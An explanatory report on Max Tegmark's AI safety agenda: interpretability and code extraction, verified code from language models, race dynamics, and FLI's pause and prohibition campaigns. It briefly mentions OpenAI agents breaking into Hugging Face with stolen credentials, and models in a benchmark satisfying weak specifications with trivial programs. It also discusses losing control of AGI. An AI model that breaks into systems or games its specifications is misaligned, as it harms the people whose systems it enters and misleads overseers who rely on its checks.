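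*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the contrast somewhat. In both types of network, each group of neurons picks out numbers at roughly regular intervals, and combining groups with different intervals leaves one answer. That is reassuring, but researchers needed years to understand simple arithmetic in networks at this level.

These discoveries matter less for the safety proof than one might expect, because in Tegmark's plan the proof applies to the extracted code, which is also what people run. If the extraction is wrong, the code still has to meet the specification, but it may lack the ability that made the network useful.

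### Grokking and what causes it

A network may have no general algorithm to extract. It can memorise its training examples, answer them perfectly and fail on everything else. Sometimes, long after memorising them, it suddenly starts to get new examples right. Researchers call this grokking and first described it in 2022.

That year Tegmark and his students explained grokking for a simple addition task. In Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), *Towards Understanding Grokking*, a network gives each number a position in space, adds the positions of the two inputs, and works out the answer from the total. Suppose it has learned that 6 + 8 = 14 but has never seen 5 + 9. If the positions of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, it will answer 14 for both. The four positions then form a parallelogram. The more parallelograms form, the more unseen sums the network gets right. When all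 of them are in place, the numbers lie evenly spaced along a line, or form a circle if the sums wrap round.

Their "effective theory", a term from physics for a simplified model that keeps the behaviour of interest, leaves out most of the network. It treats any two training examples with the same answer as a force pulling the four numbers being added towards a parallelogram. With enough examples, these forces fix the whole arrangement. When the training examples cover less than about 40% of all possible sums, the forces are usually not enough to do this, and the theory predicts that the network won't generalise however long it trains. Experiments showed a sharp change at about the same point, above which more data led to faster grokking.

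The delay comes from competition between the part of the network that arranges the positions and the part that reads off the answers. If the second part learns too fast, it memorises the answers before the positions are in order. By changing the learning rates and the pressure to keep weights small, the team could get immediate understanding, grokking, permanent memorisation, or a failure to learn even the training examples.

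Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, gave a more general account of grokking based on the overall size of a network's weights. A network can fit its training data with large weights, but handling new examples requires weights in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore memorise the training data quickly and then drift slowly into that range. The team supported this account by using it to produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic. But *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) calls *Omnigrok*'s description of the middle range too strict, and observes that no existing theory would explain grokking in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without neural networks.

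### How much code researchers have extracted

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of step 2. The team wrote 62 small tasks on lists of numbers or bits and, for each task, trained the smallest network it could find that did the task perfectly. An automatic method then simplified the network, grouped its internal states into bits or whole numbers, and searched for short formulas connecting them. For 32 tasks, this produced a Python program that was always right. GPT-4 Turbo, shown examples of the same tasks and asked for code, solved 30, but missed 13 of the 32 that the automatic method solved.

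One of the programs added binary numbers by carrying digits, much as people do on paper, and the team wrote a proof by hand in the verification language Dafny that it works for all binary numbers. So every software step of Tegmark's plan has worked at least once, on a toy problem. The method failed on running totals modulo 7, the same arithmetic as the weekday sum, and on any network that stored information in continuous quantities. Michaud and colleagues call their work a "modest first attempt", and it is still very far from working on a language model.

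Sparse autoencoders looked like a way to narrow that gap, since they work on large models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Tegmark's group and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, then tested their usefulness by comparing ways of training probes. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect something, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. If sparse autoencoders really find the concepts that a model uses, probes built on their features should do better than other probes.

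The team used 113 datasets and five standard methods such as logistic regression. For each dataset they chose the probe that did best on validation data, then scored it on separate test data, with and without the autoencoder probes among the candidates. Under normal conditions an autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered the average score. The team also tried scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test examples unlike the training ones, where readable features should have helped most, but the probes didn't help on average there either. Kantamneni and colleagues say the result doesn't rule out other uses, and finding the weekday circle is one of those. But it is a serious setback for extraction, and it is more convincing because it came from people who had used the tool successfully.

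### Asking AI for verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro also considered a second route, in which a language model writes both the code and the proof. In 2023 they worried that a system able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, by which point it could be too late. For ordinary programming, this route has now progressed further than extraction.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), with Tegmark as the last author, use "vericoding" to mean having a language model write a program and a proof that it meets a specification. In "vibe coding", by contrast, a person describes a program in plain English and gets code without such a proof. The team collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine language models on most of them. A model usually had five attempts at each, with the checker's error messages to guide it. The three languages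 were Dafny, Verus (which verifies programs in Rust) and Lean (designed mainly for mathematical proofs).

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

No single model reached the 82%, and most of the solvable tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. Progress was fast, though. On an older set of 782 Dafny problems, where the program already exists and only the proof is missing, the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025.

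Those models are now well out of date, and AI has become much better at finding proofs. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that the Lean version of the proof was originally 17.4 million lines long, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. No person could have read the first version, but a computer could check it. Tegmark and Omohundro said this would happen when an AI is better at proving things than the people who have to trust it. They wrote in 2023 that AI could not yet do all the theorem-proving they needed but soon would, and they were largely right about that.

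### What a proof leaves out

Nobody has defined what it means for an AI to be safe as precisely as mathematicians have defined the Riemann hypothesis. The main objection, which Andrew Dickson makes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that a proof covers a model of the world, and the world is too messy for such models. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules, and that even with the rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees. Engineers have known this for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of proof have mostly dismissed it.

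Biology is the hardest case. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers to require proof that a sequence is safe, and such a proof would need a model of what the sequence would do inside a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that modelling biology this well would take something like a thousand years of progress. He likes verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety, and he thinks anyone who built it instead of generally capable AI would lose out to competitors.

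Even the easy specifications are harder than they look. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and a login program that provably obeyed this rule would have let in anyone who had them.

Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far was some evidence of big obstacles, but he expected the coming decade to be different because people would face much more powerful adversaries and AI would become much better at mathematics. He was right about the mathematics, but that answers only the part of the objection about the effort proofs take, since proving theorems faster doesn't show what an untested molecule does in the liver.

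*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a better answer by arguing that the world model doesn't have to be exact. It can include its own uncertainty and err on the side of overestimating danger, and people can define harm separately for each setting. That seems workable for an insulin pump. For a superintelligence acting throughout the economy, the model would have to cover every future effect relevant to safety, and if it overestimated danger enough to do that, almost no action might count as safe.

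Faster proof-finding could remove whole classes of flaws from operating systems, encryption and the enclosures in which companies test AI agents, and people can already write specifications for much of that software. It helps much less with writing the specification for a general-purpose AI. Tegmark and Omohundro would have AI help with that too, but people can trust an untrusted AI's proof because a 300-line program can check it, and no such program can check whether a specification matches what people meant.

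The vericoding benchmark already contains small examples. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language. Where a Dafny specification was too weak, the models wrote trivial programs that satisfied it, and the proofs were valid.

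## The race to AGI, the pause letter and the call for a ban

Tegmark wants nobody to build a superintelligence yet, because nobody can yet fully specify a safe one. The usual objection is that somebody else will build it anyway. The Omegas in *Life 3.0* act on that belief, and by 2024 people in Washington were discussing a national strategy based on it. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues that the strategy would be self-defeating.

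### A race that nobody wins

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls the strategy the "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, block its adversaries' supply, and scale up AI quickly. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that joined. Eventually its rivals would be better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete.

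Tegmark objects that this works only if the winner controls what it has built. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because he expects whoever finishes first to lose control, and then both sides lose. He thinks that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

He gives technical reasons for expecting control to fail. Most of what companies call alignment, he says, trains a model not to say bad things, which is different from training it not to have bad goals. The most capable systems also combine a language model with memory, code and other tools, and in 2024 there was hardly any research on controlling such combinations. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for control. He argued that a company claiming to have a secret plan would be lying, because a company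 with a real one would share it so that, if a rival won the race, the rival's AGI would at least be under control. But a company might keep a real plan secret because sharing it would help rivals win.

A simple game shows how much follows from his premise. The numbers are illustrative and are not Tegmark's. Two governments each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If one wins the race and keeps control of its AGI, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If the winner loses control, both get 0. Let *p* be the chance of losing control if anyone races, and suppose two racers are equally likely to win. If both race, each expects 6(1 − *p*), where 6 is the average of 10 and 2 and 1 − *p* is the chance that the winner keeps control.

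| One government's expected payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 6 | 2(1−*p*) |
| It races | 10(1−*p*) | 6(1−*p*) |

If the rival holds back, a government can expect more than 6 from racing only when *p* is below 0.4. Above that, neither government gains by breaking an agreement to hold back. At Tegmark's estimate of 90%, a government that raced alone could expect 1 instead of 6. So he is right that a selfish government can have good reason to stay out of the race.

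But if the rival is racing anyway, racing is worth three times as much as holding back for any *p* below 100%. Two governments that both understand the danger may therefore keep racing because each expects the other to. The higher *p* is, the less trust they need to hold back. At 50%, a government does better by holding back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. At 90%, it needs to be only about 7% sure. Each government will also act on its own estimate of *p*, which may be much lower than Tegmark's.

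The game leaves out the corner-cutting he expects. If adding a second racer reduced the chance of keeping control to less than a third of what it would be with only one, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival who raced. A reduction that large is possible, but claiming it is much stronger than claiming that racing is dangerous.

Tegmark borrows a line from the film *WarGames*, in which a computer concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". One reader of the essay replied that the winning move is agreement, which is quite different from not playing. The objection is fair, because a country that stays out alone is still exposed to whatever its rival builds. The argument therefore works only if each side can also check that the other is holding back.

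### Tool AI

Tegmark would instead go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. He thinks it can deliver almost everything people now want from AI, including new medicines, fewer road deaths and customised education. If beneficial AGI takes another couple of decades, he would rather wait.

Tegmark would regulate AI the way governments regulate medicines. A company would have to show that its product meets a safety standard before releasing it, and the standard would be stricter for more dangerous products, just as the rules for fentanyl are stricter than the rules for hammers. For the most dangerous systems, the company would have to quantify the risk. Regulators require a jet engine's risk of failure to be below 0.0001% per hour and a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown to be below 0.0001% per year, and he wants AGI developers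 to supply a comparable figure. Since an uncontrollable system could do harm before its release, he would also regulate development, as governments already do for research that could start a pandemic.

Tegmark thinks countries can start regulating AI without a treaty. Countries adopted drug and aviation standards out of self-interest and harmonised them later. He expects the United States and China to do the same with AI and then press other countries to follow, so that companies can't escape the rules by moving.

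Tegmark answered some of the objections that readers raised on the forum LessWrong. One reader asked about the long-standing argument that tool AI only looks safer than other kinds. Tegmark replied that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so a system without a quantitative guarantee would fail the standard and nobody could release it. The reader answered that an autonomous agent would then count as a tool if people could control it, which made "tool AI" a new name for safe AI. That seems right about the essay's definition. A more useful definition excludes systems that combine generality, high ability and autonomy, so AlphaFold qualifies but an AI that can run a company by itself doesn't. Even that boundary is hard to enforce, because engineers can turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools and letting it run.

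Another reader pointed out that a harmless assistant could help somebody build a dangerous system. Tegmark said that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. A third reader asked what would happen to o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released the month before. Nobody knew how to give a confident quantitative guarantee for it, so a strict regulator would have had to ban it. This is the hardest objection, because nobody has a test for general-purpose AI equivalent to running jet engines for thousands of hours and counting the failures. Until somebody invents one, Tegmark's standard would effectively ban any system that regulators considered dangerous enough to need a quantitative guarantee, which may include products that companies already sell.

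Tegmark wrote that he had yet to hear a version of the China objection that made sense if the race is suicidal. He added that China's leaders seemed more concerned about extinction than Western ones. A reader called the evidence for this fairly weak and suggested that Amodei probably fears permanent authoritarian rule more than loss of control. Tegmark answered that building AGI without a convincing plan to control it would still be crazy, and that the US and China could both keep developing controllable tools while nuclear deterrence kept the peace. Someone else asked what he would recommend if it became clear that China's leaders wanted AGI as fast as possible. In the game, a government usually does better by racing in that case.

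### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI first called for a slowdown on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly, and that the laboratories and outside experts should use the pause to write shared safety rules.

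The second demand came in October 2025, in a one-sentence statement that Hardin (2026) quotes in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until most scientists agree that people can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so.

The 2025 demand is stricter than the 2023 pause but covers less. The pause had a minimum length and applied to anything stronger than a particular model, a threshold that every leading system has since passed. The prohibition has no end date but applies only to superintelligence, which leaves out most of what AI companies sell. It is unclear who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support would be enough, to meet the conditions for lifting it. Developers may also be unable to tell in advance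 whether a training run will produce a superintelligence.

Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only required adequate safety measures. The "prohibition" in the sentence is conditional, much like the one on selling a drug that regulators haven't approved.

When he wrote *Life 3.0*, Tegmark already wanted the control problem solved before anyone built superintelligence, but his approach has since changed. In 2017 he relied on research and on voluntary principles such as those from Asilomar, and he thought giving up technology broadly would take a global totalitarian state. In 2023 FLI complained in its letter that the planning those principles called for "is not happening". By 2024 he thought AGI would probably arrive before a way to control it, and he saw drug regulation as a kind of prohibition that democracies already accept.

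That comparison only partly resolves his old worry about totalitarianism, because a country that allowed an uncontrollable AI could harm everybody, while one that allows unsafe drugs mostly harms its own patients. Tegmark's plan accounts for this by having the United States and China strong-arm the rest of the world. How much force that would take depends largely on whether training such systems continues to need enormous data centres, which inspectors can find.

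In a post quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark now also divides AI safety researchers into those who want to race to superintelligence "safely" and those who don't want to race at all. He says he offered the 2025 statement to the chief executive of every leading American AI company, and none of them signed.

### What the pause letter achieved

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no pause followed. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI explained that the letter had leaked early and that people had maliciously added false names, and acknowledged that some genuine signatories disagreed with parts of it.

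FLI's letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, the four responded with some of the sharpest criticism of the letter. They said FLI was concentrating on hypothetical future minds and ignoring harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and flooding the internet with synthetic text and images. They wanted laws that made companies disclose how they built their systems and answer for the results.

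Critics of the pause letter were right that a pause on larger models would do nothing for people whom existing ones had harmed. But pausing larger models and helping those people conflict less than they suggested. FLI mentioned propaganda and lost jobs in the letter, and a law requiring companies to prove their products safe would help against harm from both existing and larger models.

The charge that the letter was futile is harder to answer. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected it to stop companies from working on more powerful models. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which no company could pause alone. He still considered the letter a success, because worrying aloud about AI had gone from taboo to mainstream. He pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the British government's plans for a summit on AI safety. The letter was one of several possible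 causes of this change. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject before FLI published the letter, and in May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a separate statement about the risk of extinction.

Another objection is that a pause in 2023 would have been useless even if everyone had observed it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that researchers would have had nothing to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone seriously or to act coherently as agents, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a good point about experiments, but it is weaker against the letter's other purpose, regulation, because governments could have started on licensing, audits and inspections without waiting for models that misbehaved.

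### Do 95% of Americans reject the race?

FLI released a poll with the 2025 statement, which Tegmark summed up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), FLI reports that 5% of adults support the status quo of fast, unregulated development and 73% support robust regulation. In the same poll, 64% think superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

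For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through online panels. It weighted the sample to match the national population, and the margin of error was 2.2 points.

Tegmark's 95% includes everyone except the 5% who wanted the technology "as quickly as possible", but many of the others had not rejected a race. About 11% thought companies should develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. The pollsters classed another 16% as ambiguous, and a few people weren't sure. The relevant figure for Tegmark's claim is the 64% who either never want superhuman AI (30%) or would wait for proof of safety (34%).

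Even the 5% depends on how the firm asked. When it asked about unrestricted development as a separate item, 39% of the people who knew least about AI supported it. That group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone amount to about 6% of all adults. The 73% has a similar weakness, because respondents could support several approaches. The three most popular were regulating AI "like software", heavy regulation, and testing on the model of pharmaceuticals. Respondents clearly wanted rules, though not necessarily the ones Tegmark proposes.

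Before giving their opinions, respondents read that superhuman AI might bring "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", which is fair. They also read that many researchers believe it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which is more contested. Fifty-nine percent of respondents thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

Other polls have found similar views, but smaller majorities. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little about AI. Tegmark could safely say that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules, but his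 figure of 95% overstates the majority.

### An unusual coalition

The people who signed the 2025 statement agree on little else. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim signed, as did Prince Harry and the Pope's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti. With such a range of signers, it would be hard to dismiss the demand as partisan or anti-technology. But the statement is a single sentence and doesn't commit them to a method of enforcement, the issue that would be most likely to split such a group.

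FLI tried to give the alliance a fuller programme with a declaration it published in March 2026. About 90 political, community and thought leaders had met behind closed doors at a New Orleans hotel in January to settle the text, according to i-SCOOP's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The declaration opposes a "race to replace" people as creators, caregivers, companions and workers. Its five parts deal with human control, concentrated power, human experience, liberty and the accountability of companies. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed, according to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The signatories include Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft.

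FLI again commissioned a poll, this time asking 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements. According to *New Poll* (2026), the most popular principle was that humanity must remain in control of AI, which 83% chose. That is less impressive than it sounds, because hardly anyone would argue for the opposite, and AI companies also say that people should stay in control. FLI said in a release on the declaration (2026) that it would spend up to $8 million on advertisements to reach voters, which were running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

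### The companies talk about slowing down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. On 12 September Amodei, whose entente Tegmark had attacked two years earlier, called for companies to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk soon said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

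Amodei's first reason is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees, and he mentions FLI's letter only to say that its idea was premature. Tegmark's campaign may have made such a call easier to issue, but nothing in Amodei's account suggests that it changed his mind.

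Anthropic was ahead of its competitors by then, so the proposal looked convenient for the company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that delaying one training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He prefers another proposal from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model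 for AI research. In his group's modelling, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build it. In terms of the game, he expects careful developers to lower *p* enough to make going ahead worthwhile. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough for that, and America's lead over China is too short to allow many more. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. If China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as he could without falling behind, which is also a possible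 answer to the question Tegmark's reader asked in 2024.

In February, after Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War in a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Tegmark had explained why he doesn't want to depend on companies' restraint. In *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he praised the company but said that people's safety and rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to put the limits into law. The same objection applies to a training delay that Anthropic chose and can end when it likes. Amodei now accepts part of this objection, since he wants the government to be able to block the release and training of models that pose an unacceptable risk.
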